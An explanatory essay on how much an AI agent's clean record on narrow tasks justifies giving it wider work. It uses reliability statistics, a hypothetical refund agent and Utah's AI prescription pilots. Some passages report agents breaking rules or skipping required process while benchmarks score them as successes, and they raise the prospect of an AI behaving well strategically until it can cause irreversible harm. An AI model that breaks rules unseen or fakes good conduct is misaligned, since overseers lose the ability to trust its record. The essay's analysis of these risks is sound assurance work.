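# How much a track record on narrow tasks should count toward trusting more general AI

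## What a track record measures, and what changes when an AI is given more to do

Organisations often start by letting an AI agent handle one kind of request. An agent is a program built on a language model that acts through software tools, for instance by looking up an order or issuing a payment. Staff watch for failures, and the organisation gives the agent more to do as its clean record grows. Individual users do much the same. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving its steps in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often.

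A system's track record is its observed successes and failures on the tasks people have given it. The practice rests on inferring from that record that widening, meaning letting the system do more, is safe. Whether the inference holds depends on what a record measures, and engineers worked out much of that for ordinary software decades before language models existed.

### Failure probability and the operational profile

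The central quantity is the failure probability, the chance that a system fails on a task drawn at random from those it meets in use. It has two ingredients. One is the operational profile, which is the list of demands a system meets in use, with how often each occurs. The other is how the system behaves on each demand. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, combines them in a sum over every possible demand x:

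failure probability = Σ p(x) × f(x)

Here p(x) is the share of all demands that are x, and f(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so its f(x) is better read as the chance that it fails on x.

The system determines f, but its users determine p. Two people running the same program can therefore have different failure probabilities, because one of them asks more often for the things it gets wrong. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on two sets of reading questions. It got 90.9% right on yes/no questions about short passages and 55.2% on high-school multiple-choice questions. For a hypothetical user whose questions are nine-tenths yes/no, those scores imply failure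 about 13% of the time, compared with about 41% if the mix is reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same sets, so its failure rates for the two mixes are about 11% and 15%. A track record is therefore a good guide to wider use when a system is about equally good at everything, but a poor one when the system has a weakness that its present users rarely encounter.

Such weak spots can stay hidden for a long time. Zhao cites a 1984 study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. By Zhao's arithmetic, removing a hundred of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years prevents 0.2. A system can therefore have many faults and still be reliable as long as p(x) is tiny for the demands that trigger them, but p(x)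 may not stay tiny when the system moves to other work.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a system has handled N tasks without a failure, and each task was drawn independently from the same operational profile. If the system's probability of failing a task were q, the chance of such a record would be (1 − q)^N. That chance is below 5% when q is above about 3/N, so the record rules out failure rates above about 3/N at 95% confidence.

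Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, a figure that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to safety tests of AI models. Ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000, and each further tenfold reduction requires ten times as many trials. Strictly, 95% confidence describes how often the method errs. To estimate the probability that a particular system is safe, an assessor also needs a prior confidence, which is a view of how likely the system was to be safe before anyone had observed it at work.

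Independence is the assumption that most often fails in practice. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) analysed 456 recorded runs of a telecom customer-service agent, none of which broke a rule against making more than one tool call per message. If the runs are counted as 456 independent trials, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.66%. But the runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and an agent that gets a task right once tends to get it right again. Counting tasks instead of runs raises the bound to 2.6%, four times as high. Similar cases cluster in real workloads too. For example, a bad batch of one product can generate hundreds of nearly identical complaints in a week.

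The bound also holds only if somebody would have noticed a failure, because a failure that nobody notices is recorded as a success. Zhao treats the procedure for judging outcomes as a measuring instrument with errors of its own.

### The refund agent

Suppose an AI agent at an online shop has handled 3,000 refund requests without a failure. If the requests were independent and staff would have caught any mistake, the 3/N rule puts its failure rate on refunds below 0.1%, which is probably lower than that of the people it replaced. Its owner is now considering giving it all customer-account work. Refunds would make up 60% of the new job, and the other 40% would be tasks the agent has never done, such as changing addresses, settling disputed charges and closing accounts.

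To bound the failure rate on the wider job, the owner can split the sum by kind of task. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for teams of AI agents, describing the operational profile as a set of shares that add up to one. For refunds the bound is 0.1%. For the rest there is no record, so with no assumption linking the new tasks to the old, the bound is 100%:

0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 100% ≈ 40%

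Anyone would expect an agent that is good at refunds to get at least some changes of address right. That expectation may well be correct, but the 3,000 refunds include no changes of address, so it rests on a belief about how performance on one kind of task relates to performance on another. The bound for the wider job depends almost entirely on that belief.

| Assumption about the new tasks | Bound on failures in the wider job |
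|---|---|
| None | about 40% |
| They fail at most 100 times as often as the refund bound | about 4% |
| They fail at most 10 times as often | about 0.5% |
| They fail no more often than the refund bound | 0.1% |

The record is the same in every row. A longer record would not help much, since the bound in the top row would still be 40% after 3 million clean refunds.

The same gap exists in tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets bounds on what an agent could do after release, but they hold only if its success rates in the test are at least as high as those it would reach in deployment. The paper calls this the transport assumption and says that the test does not check it.

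The owner can replace the assumption with evidence by trying the agent on the new tasks under supervision. If the 5% chance of error is divided equally between the two kinds of work, about 160 new tasks completed without a failure, sampled in their real proportions, would bring the bound for the whole job down to 1%. Getting it back to 0.1% would take more than 5,000, so direct testing requires much more work when even an occasional failure is unacceptable.

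### Four kinds of widening

Giving the agent all customer-account work widens its role by adding new tasks. An owner can also widen the role by sending the agent more of the same work, giving it new powers, or moving the job to a newer model. These changes affect different parts of the calculation, though people tend to discuss them together.

Giving an AI more of the same tasks increases the expected number of failures even if p and f stay the same, though it looks like the most harmless change. At a failure rate of 0.1%, we should expect three failures in the next 3,000 refunds and a thousand in the next million. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without any failure. That probability falls quickly as the number of tasks grows. At the same 0.1% rate, the chance of completing 1,000 tasks in a row without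 a failure is 37%, and the chance of completing 5,000 is under 1%.

How quickly risk grows with the number of attempts also depends on whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent tried each step ten times in testing and failed every time. They calculate how many single-step attempts the agent could make in deployment before this record no longer supports a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. The limit is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

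Volume can also change the profile. A refund agent that pays out on a large scale attracts people who study how to fool it, and Zhao notes that attackers who adapt to a system's defences may not follow the pattern of ordinary use.

New tasks change p by moving weight onto demands the record does not cover. They are one cause of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those it meets later. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that recognises tumours in medical images. The model is trained on images from one scanner and then receives images from another hospital's equipment. A type of tumour absent from the training images would be a larger shift. The model's task is the same in both cases, so distribution shift can occur while the system's owner believes nothing has changed.

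Some shifts are too small for a person to notice. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's formatting, but not its meaning, shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. That model is old and weak by current standards, and the result doesn't show how often such formats occur in real use. But it does show that a language model, unlike a calculator, can perform very differently on tasks that seem the same to a person. Robustness to one change is also poor evidence of robustness to another. In the project CSET describes, Stanford researchers compared more than 500 image models on five measures of reliability and found that almost every adjustment to training improved only one of them. The main exception was starting from a model already trained on broad data.

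New powers increase the harm an agent's failures can do. If the shop lets its agent approve refunds of any size, or issue them without a staff check, the requests stay the same and the failure probability might stay at 0.1%, but the worst failure costs far more. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone. They recommend stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents.

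If staff had been correcting the agent's mistakes before they took effect, the clean record reflects the work of the agent and the staff together, and there is no record of how the agent performs without a reviewer. An owner doesn't have to remove the reviewer just because the technology allows it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from how capable an agent is.

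If a newer model replaces f, the refund requests keep arriving in the same proportions, but the 3,000 successes belong to the old model. Huang defines the system under assessment as the model together with its prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, and warns that a change to any of these may change how it behaves. A newer model is generally better on average, but it can still fail at something its predecessor did correctly every time. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability, which they measured by whether a model gives consistent results across repeated runs, handles rewording and faults, and can predict when it is likely to be wrong.

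Upgrades often combine several of these changes. A company might adopt a new model, connect it to more tools and, because it is better, give it harder work. Each change then needs its own linking assumption.

### Skill and conduct

Whether the refund agent's record is clean depends on what counts as a failure. Skill is whether a system can do a task, while conduct is whether it stays honest and within its limits while doing it. An agent that skips the identity check but pays the right sum to the right customer has shown skill and bad conduct, yet a record that tracks only payments would list this as a success.

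Current agents can often reach the right outcome without following the required process. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance, with simulated customers. In one example, two agents file identical disputes over a bank transaction, but only one tells the customer about a requirement to confirm the dispute in writing. US rules require that notice in this case. Of the 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right outcome, but only 13.8% both reached it and followed the required process. In banking, 94% of runs reached the right outcome and 6% did both.

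Much of that verdict depends on a language model acting as judge, which alone rejected 329 of the 466 runs with a good outcome and a bad process. A human expert reviewed 120 runs and agreed with about 95% of the process failures the judge had flagged. The team had used those same runs to refine the judge, so this figure probably overstates its accuracy, but errors would have to be many times more common to close a gap this large.

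In Huang's telecom runs, company policy forbade the agent to restore a phone line after its contract had ended. The agent restored one anyway in 30 runs, and the benchmark scored 22 of those runs as successes because of its scoring method. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes this family of tests as comparing the final state of a database and the agent's closing message with a reference answer, so an agent can get full marks even if it breaks rules along the way.

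Huang also proves the general result that a bound on the rate of bad outcomes, however tight, implies no bound on the rate of rule-breaking unless something further connects the two. For example, the refund agent could have made 3,000 correct payments while skipping the identity check each time.

An agent can also follow the rules without getting the work done. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software, and some of its tasks include explicit prohibitions. Agents broke none of the prohibitions in 91.2% of the trials on those tasks, but fully completed the task in only 66.8%. In most of the trials they failed to complete, they had stayed within the rules. An owner who gives an agent more to do based on good conduct alone may get one that is well behaved but not much use.

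An AI's skill and its conduct can diverge, so each needs its own track record and its own assumption linking that record to the new tasks. Someone might reasonably believe that skill at refunds carries over to disputed charges but doubt that restraint with small sums carries over to large ones. An AI might also behave well strategically, for only as long as it gains by doing so, which was never a possibility with ordinary software.

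### Five views on how much the record should count

People largely agree on the arithmetic but disagree about which linking assumptions a narrow record can justify. Their answers fall into five broad views.

- Widen use step by step as the clean record grows, because each stage provides evidence for the next and limits the damage if something goes wrong.
- Count the record at a calculated discount, which depends on its length, on prior confidence and on how closely the new work resembles the old.
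- Trust reasons rather than records, by requiring a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe for a stated use.
- Treat the good behaviour of today's systems as real evidence about the stronger AI that will follow them.
- Stop counting the record once an AI could do irreversible harm, because a system waiting for its chance would have the same clean record as a trustworthy one.

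## The case for widening use step by step as a clean record grows

Some failures only show up in use, because no laboratory test reproduces everything that customers, patients or other drivers will do. An organisation that waits for complete proof before using a system will therefore never use it. If it starts with a few low-stakes cases and has people check them, it can learn how the system behaves while mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. It can then use what it learns to decide on the next stage.

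Developers and regulators already widen use in steps. OpenAI releases a series of increasingly powerful models, an approach it calls iterative deployment. It has argued since 2023 that this gives people and institutions time to adapt and shows what goes wrong while the stakes are fairly low. California requires driverless-car companies to obtain separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing with nobody at the wheel, and for public use. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, describe starting small and then expanding as common practice for new systems generally, and work out how much confidence each stage can justify.

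### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began letting Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician had already issued. The state has published an unusual amount about the scheme. The AI asks patients about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health, and refers complicated cases to a physician. It may not start or change a treatment, or renew a controlled drug. The state or the company can end the 12-month agreement at any time.

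The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It relaxes supervision in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
- From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

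Fortune (2026) reported a stricter rule, in which physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category. But the contract bases the count on patients across the whole programme, and Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the rule the same way.

This matters because the contract's list has 192 drugs in nine classes, and some classes could have hardly any record of their own by the end of phase one. For example, five of the drugs prevent blood clots. If patients divided evenly across the list, six or seven of the first 250 would be taking one of these. Even with no failures in seven patients, the true failure rate could be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence.

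In May, the state released results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%. A second physician reviewed those cases and usually thought the renewal was fine. At least one of the two physicians approved in 97% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

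The 97% figure is biased upward because only cases that the first physician had not approved got a second opinion, which could turn a no into a yes but never the reverse. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

Physicians often disagree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides officials prepared for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. Many of the AI's errors were also on the side of caution. Physicians thought 31% of the cases it referred to them had not needed referral.

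After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found potential weaknesses. The state's slides list one drug as removed from the programme. After seven months, the trial was still in phase one.

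Supporters can fairly say this is how staged widening should work. The first stage exposed doubtful decisions while a physician could still stop them, and nobody rushed into the next stage.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the programme immediately, complaining that nobody had consulted it. It also warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined, saying a physician was still reviewing every refill.

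That is a good answer for phase one, but the board's warning applies more strongly to the later phases. If a harm takes a year to appear, a record of a few months will look clean whether or not the harm is coming. Staging works best when each stage lasts much longer than failures take to appear.

### Why only the next stage has to be safe

Staging also offers a way around the problem that a record alone can't establish a very low failure rate before a system is in wide use.

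American drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe. This is the same 3/N rule we applied to refunds, but for a much rarer failure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

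Evidence from before the road test reduces the miles required, but not by enough. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target still needs 69 million miles, and that starting confidence is a strong assumption about cars that have not yet driven on public roads.

Aviation regulators set an even harder target, no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. By the 3/N rule, demonstrating this would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. Western regulators don't require that demonstration for software, and instead accept evidence that the developers followed good engineering practice.

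But nobody needs all of that confidence at the start. Suppose a new type of aircraft will eventually fly tens of millions of hours, but in the first few months a handful of aircraft might fly only a few thousand. Allowing those first flights requires confidence about only a few thousand hours. If those hours pass without an accident, they become evidence about the next, longer period.

Bishop and colleagues call this process confidence bootstrapping. The assessor estimates the chance that nothing will go wrong before the next decision, rather than whether the failure rate is below one in a billion. They present this as a more modest aim than certifying an aircraft type for life, and one that people can rigorously argue for and check.

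### From a clean record to a confidence horizon

The calculation starts with a prior confidence, P, that the system has no dangerous faults at all. This has to come from evidence gathered before operation, such as the quality of the design, checks on the code and laboratory tests. There is a remaining probability of 1 − P that the system does have a fault, which causes a mishap on some unknown fraction q of tasks. (A mishap is whatever kind of failure the assessor wants to rule out.)

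A system with no dangerous faults will never have a mishap, however long it runs. So if P is the probability that a system has no such faults, its chance of getting through any amount of future work safely is at least P, even before it has a record.

The 3/N rule doesn't account for this possibility, so its forecasts are needlessly pessimistic. The refund agent's 3,000 clean refunds gave an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. That would still allow 15 failures in the next 15,000 refunds, so the rule gives the owner no reason to expect a clean run.

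Now suppose the system completes T tasks without a mishap. A fault-free system was certain to do this, while a faulty one had a chance of (1 − q)^T. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the system will also get through the next kT tasks is:

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + kT)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

The denominator is the chance of the clean record so far, and the numerator is the chance of a clean record through both that period and the new one.

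Nobody knows q, and most Bayesian calculations would have the assessor assign a probability to every possible value, which is hard to justify. Bishop and colleagues instead find the values that give the worst answer and report that answer. An assessor who accepts P and the model's other assumptions can then rely on the result without knowing anything else about q.

The worst fault for this purpose is one of middling frequency. The record would probably have exposed a common fault, and a very rare one probably won't appear in the next period either. Suppose the refund agent's owner has 92% prior confidence and wants to know about the next 15,000 refunds, five times as many as the agent has done:

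| How often the fault causes a mishap | Chance it stayed hidden for 3,000 refunds | Chance it appears in the next 15,000 | Overall chance of a mishap in the next 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | nearly 100% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 8,000 | 69% | 85% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

In the middle row, the owner initially saw an 8% chance that the agent had a fault. A fault that occurs once in 8,000 refunds had a 69% chance of not appearing during the clean record, so that record only lowers the owner's estimate to 5.6%. If the fault exists, it has an 85% chance of appearing in the next 15,000 refunds. Multiplying 5.6% by 85% gives a 4.8% chance that the fault will appear in those refunds.

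No other frequency gives a noticeably higher figure. So whatever the fault might be, the owner can be at least 95% confident that the next 15,000 refunds will go through without a mishap. Those 15,000 refunds are the agent's confidence horizon, the amount of future operation for which a clean record supports a stated confidence. The multiple k is 5.

For a given prior confidence and target, the number of further tasks a clean record supports is a fixed multiple, k, of the record's length. With 92% prior confidence, 300 clean refunds would support another 1,500, and 30,000 would support another 150,000.

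Bishop and colleagues illustrate this with a test fleet. Their decision maker has 80% prior confidence and wants 90% confidence of no mishap at each stage, which gives k = 3. One car drives for a month without a mishap, which justifies three cars the next month, then nine the month after. If those months are also clean, the fleet has 13 vehicle-months of clean driving, which supports 39 more, or a little over four months for nine cars.

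### How much of the trust comes from the record

A horizon of five times the record is less generous than it sounds, given the prior confidence it requires. The figures below apply Bishop and colleagues' calculations for 95% confidence to an agent with 3,000 clean refunds.

| Future work as a multiple of past work (k) | Further refunds covered | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 600 | 50% |
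| 1 | 3,000 | 82% |
| 5 | 15,000 | 92% |
| 10 | 30,000 | 93% |
| 100 | 300,000 | about 95% |

To be 95% confident in the agent for another 300,000 refunds, the owner must have been almost 95% confident before it processed its first, so the record of 3,000 clean refunds added almost nothing. Even for a future batch only five times as large as the record (k = 5), those 3,000 refunds raised the guaranteed confidence only from 92% to 95%.

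A clean record supports small expansions much better than large ones. An owner who sees a 50% chance that the agent has a dangerous fault can still, after 3,000 clean refunds, be 95% confident that the next 600 will be clean. At this scale the confidence comes mostly from the operating record, which is the strongest mathematical support for widening gradually. An organisation needs only modest prior confidence that the agent is safe to expand by a fifth at a time, but it needs near certainty to expand a hundredfold.

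However, small steps limit only the risk of each decision, not the risk of the whole programme. As long as the record stays clean, the owner who started at 50% can keep taking steps that each carry at most a 5% chance of a mishap. But if the agent runs indefinitely, the guaranteed chance that it never has a mishap is still only 50%. Staging gives the owner opportunities to stop and limits how much a bad system is used before someone discovers the problem. That is valuable when a single mishap is tolerable, but much less so when the first one could be a disaster.

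The prior confidence can also be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues mention the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was certain to destroy the rocket despite expensive development and checking. Since so much depends on the prior, some engineers would rather examine the reasons for it than argue about how long the record should be.

### How growth uses up the horizon

The horizon is an amount of work, so the calendar time it covers depends on how fast the system works. If use stays constant, a multiple of 5 means that two clean months support the next ten.

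It lasts less long when use is growing. Suppose a factory adds vehicles to a fleet at a steady rate. The fleet's total operation then grows with the square of time, because there are more vehicles and the early ones have been running for longer. A horizon of five times past operation ends when the total has grown sixfold, which takes √6 ≈ 2.45 times as long as the record has lasted. After one year, the horizon therefore extends another 1.45 years instead of five. The general formula for steady growth is:

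horizon in calendar time = (√(k + 1) − 1) × time elapsed

A sudden expansion shortens the period that a clean record supports more than a gradual one does. Bishop and colleagues consider five vehicles that run without a mishap for 24 months on a restricted site, such as a mine. With k = 5, that record supports another 600 vehicle-months, which would last the five vehicles ten years. If the operator starts adding ten vehicles a month, this horizon drops to about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that would keep it from falling below about 15 months. The operator can therefore choose a growth rate that leaves enough time to notice problems and react.

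AI companies can expand much faster than vehicle factories because copying software costs almost nothing. If use doubles every three months, total use grows sixfold in just under eight months, so a horizon with k = 5 stays at about eight months however long the clean record becomes. If the refund agent took a year to handle its 3,000 refunds and its vendor then installed it in a hundred similar shops, those shops would together handle the next 15,000 refunds in about 18 days.

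### What a promotion threshold establishes

Few organisations calculate a horizon. They more often pick a number of successful runs after which they will relax supervision. The numbers below are the highest failure rates consistent with such a record at 95% confidence, if the runs are independent and none fails.

| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
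| 1,250 | 0.24% |

A system that fails a quarter of its tasks will still complete ten in a row about once in every 18 runs of ten. A team that tests 18 such systems on ten tasks each should expect about one to pass all ten, and that streak can feel convincing, especially to someone who watched it.

Whether 250 is enough depends on how many patients the next stage covers and how much harm a mistake could do there. At a failure rate of 1.2%, we should expect 12 mistakes among the next 1,000 patients. In phase two of the Utah trial, physicians would discover them after the prescriptions had gone out. This may be acceptable for allergy tablets, where a mistaken renewal is easy to correct, but less so for a drug that prevents strokes. A single round number for all 192 drugs on the list can't reflect differences in either scale or harm.

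Real records usually contain some failures, so a threshold also has to specify how many are acceptable. Utah did this in a second trial, with Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric medication. The Utah Department of Commerce says that physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Legion can pass the first stage with at most four disagreements, which would be consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to 3.6%. It can pass the second with at most nine, which would be consistent with a rate of up to about 1.6%.

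Doctronic's contract lists the measures that reviewers will track in each phase, including agreement with physicians, but sets no score that the AI must reach. The 91% agreement from the first five months would be well below Legion's first threshold, and even the more flattering 97% would miss it. The comparison is a little unfair, because Doctronic's AI handles a much wider range of drugs and because a physician who asks for a blood test may not think the renewal was a mistake. Still, Legion's approach seems better, because a threshold fixed in advance prevents anyone from deciding afterwards that whatever the AI scored was good enough.

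Doctronic can't use the confidence horizon either if a mishap means any disagreement with a physician, because its record includes some. If a mishap means a serious safety incident, the record in the state's three-month update was clean. But physicians were approving every renewal then, and in phase two they can no longer stop a bad one in advance. The disagreements are more useful evidence than the clean safety record, because they help show what would have happened without the reviewers.

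### When the calculation applies

Bishop and colleagues say their result assumes that the probability of a mishap stays the same, which is certain only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes. It also assumes that the tasks in the record are a fair sample of the tasks to come. Driving in summer is poor evidence about driving in winter, and a single test car can't sample every region where a fleet will operate.

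AI companies routinely break the first condition. After the early results in Utah, one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might well be good for patients, since physicians thought many of the referrals unnecessary. But the tuned system would approve cases that the old one passed to a physician, and it has no record of approving such cases. Bishop and colleagues would still count the old record if someone showed, with a separate argument, that a change does not make the system less safe.

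The starting assumption, some confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, is also harder to justify for a complex system than for a very simple one. Bishop and colleagues do not expect substantial confidence of this kind in a car for general use on public roads, and it would be at least as hard to justify for a language model that reads customers' messages.

One solution is to place the confidence in a simpler component. Many self-driving vehicles have a separate safety monitor, which might do little more than brake when an obstacle gets too close. The refund agent's owner could use a few lines of ordinary code to reject any payment that exceeds the original order or goes to a different card. The owner might reasonably be 92% confident that this check has no faults. The horizon would then cover overpayments and payments to the wrong card, but not bad decisions about who deserves a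 refund.

The other solution is to claim only that the failure rate is very low. If the owner is 92% confident that it is at most one in a million, the confidence for the next 15,000 refunds falls from 95% to about 94%. If the claim is at most one in 100,000, the confidence can't exceed 86%, because an agent that only just meets this standard has a 14% chance of at least one failure in 15,000 refunds. Within this method, even a long clean record can't raise that limit. Bishop and colleagues note that an assessor who starts by claiming a failure rate of at most one in a thousand would still be predicting failures at that rate after a billion clean tasks, which is absurd. The assessor needs new evidence of other kinds to claim a lower rate.

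The method also cannot be used after a mishap, because a single one destroys the confidence built up so far. Bishop and colleagues think this is appropriate early on, when an accident would be a strong sign that something is wrong. But a system that performs millions of tasks will eventually have a mishap even if it is acceptably safe. Ordinary statistics can estimate its failure rate after enough mishaps, but other methods are needed between the first mishap and that point. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend their calculation for the early operation of cars on public roads, and probably for the whole life of vehicles that do well-understood work in places such as mines and factories.

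All of this applies only to more of the same work. The refund agent's horizon covers 15,000 further refunds, but not new tasks or a higher spending limit.

One kind of widening can easily lead to another. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, warns of "scope creep" in Utah, where a vendor might significantly change an AI tool after its adoption without the same scrutiny. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs once its system has proved safe, but renewing prescriptions for tablets and inhalers would not show that the system can handle injections.

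Utah started a new track record when it allowed AI to write first prescriptions, which Doctronic's agreement forbids. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a trial by another company, Nolla Health, that began in September. The trial covers only creams and other topical treatments for acne that is not severe. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions every day. After that, the checks drop to a weekly sample. Even if the first 100 prescriptions are all sound, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, so the daily reviews of the next 500 will be an important part of the test.

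## The case for counting the record at a calculated discount

The refund agent's confidence horizon covers only further refunds. Suppose its owner now wants it to settle disputed charges too. Actuaries and reliability statisticians would count its 3,000 clean refunds at a discount, rather than ignore them or treat them as proof that the agent is ready. They have several ways to calculate that discount.

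### How insurers weigh a short record

An insurer has a similar problem with a driver who has gone a year without an accident, because the driver may be careful or merely lucky. Actuaries blend the driver's own record with the average for similar drivers. The same formula works for an AI agent:

estimate = Z × own average + (1 − Z) × group average

Z is the credibility weight, the share of an estimate that rests on a system's own record, with the rest resting on what similar systems did. For a record of n tasks,

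Z = n / (n + K)

K is the number of tasks after which the two parts count equally. If K is 50, an agent's own results get half the weight after 50 tasks and 98% after 3,000.

American actuaries used formulas like this long before they could fully justify them. Longley-Cook's *An Introduction to Credibility Theory* quotes the actuary Arthur Bailey, who wrote in 1950 that their basis was a "profound mystery" to most people who came across them. In *Experience Rating and Credibility*, a report to a 1965 actuarial conference, Bühlmann derived the formula by finding the weight that minimizes the expected squared error.

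The estimate can go wrong in two ways. The agent's own average includes luck, and the group average ignores whatever is special about this agent. Let σ² be the variance of a typical agent's results from one task to the next, and τ² the variance of true averages between agents. Over n tasks the luck in an agent's average has variance σ²/n, so

expected squared error = Z² × σ²/n + (1 − Z)² × τ²

The expected squared error is smallest when Z = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n), which is n / (n + K) with K = σ²/τ². K is the amount of luck in a single result relative to the real differences between agents, so it is large when results are noisy or the agents are much alike.

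Suppose agents of this type get 90% of refunds right on average, and their true success rates have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. K is then about 50. If a new agent gets 48 of its first 50 refunds right, its own average is 96%, but the best estimate of its true success rate is 93%, halfway between its own average and the group's. If it keeps up 96% for 3,000 refunds, the estimate rises to 95.9%.

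Bühlmann's formula is appealing largely because it requires no particular distribution of scores. However, it assumes that each insured risk stays the same over time, and an AI agent changes if its vendor updates the model.

The answer also depends on which agents count as similar. These agents form the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how often something turns out well, and changing the class changes both K and the group average. Longley-Cook stresses that credibility depends on the actuary's purpose as well as on the data. Fire records from Oregon may deserve more weight in setting insurance rates for Oregon than for New York.

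### Carrying the weight over to new tasks

We can extend the formula from refunds to disputed charges by giving each agent two true scores, one for the old tasks and one for the new. We measure each score in standard deviations above or below the average agent, and call the correlation between the two scores across agents r.

If an agent's observed average on the old tasks is one standard deviation above the group's, the best estimate of its score on the new tasks is rZ standard deviations above the group's average. Z allows for luck in the old record, and r allows for agents that are good at one kind of work and ordinary at the other. With 3,000 refunds, Z is close to 1, so if r = 0.5 and the spread between agents is the same for both tasks, an agent 6 points better than average at refunds should be about 3 points better than average at disputes.

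The record does less to reduce uncertainty than to move the estimate. It removes a share r²Z of the variance in the new score, because the variance one quantity explains in another depends on the square of their correlation. Testing the agent directly on m of the new tasks would remove a share m / (m + K), if K is the same for both kinds of work. Setting the two shares equal shows how many direct trials the old record is worth:

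m = K r²Z / (1 − r²Z)

With K = 50, the results are:

| Correlation r | Worth of 300 old tasks | Worth of 3,000 old tasks | Worth of an unlimited old record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 new tasks | 16 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 36 | 47 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 114 | 196 | 213 |
| 0.99 | 263 | 1,340 | 2,463 |
| 1 | 300 | 3,000 | unlimited |

At a correlation of 0.5, the agent's 3,000 refunds provide as much evidence as about 16 disputed charges, which staff could probably supervise in a day. At 0.9, they provide as much as about 196. Even an unlimited number of refunds would barely raise either figure, so an owner who wants to know more about disputes should stop collecting refunds and try some disputes. A later section covers the correlations researchers have measured between AI tasks.

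These illustrative numbers assume that scores follow a normal distribution, as ability test results roughly do, so they suit questions such as what percentage of disputes the agent will settle correctly. They don't suit rare failures, because most agents might never make a certain catastrophic mistake while a few make it regularly, and that distribution is far from normal. A clean record also can't show whether the failure rate is one in 100,000 or one in a billion.

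K is also much larger for rare failures. If agents make some mistake once in 100,000 tasks on average, and the standard deviation between agents is about as large as that average rate, K is about 100,000. The refund agent's 3,000 tasks then get a weight of 3%, even for predicting how often it will make that mistake on future refunds.

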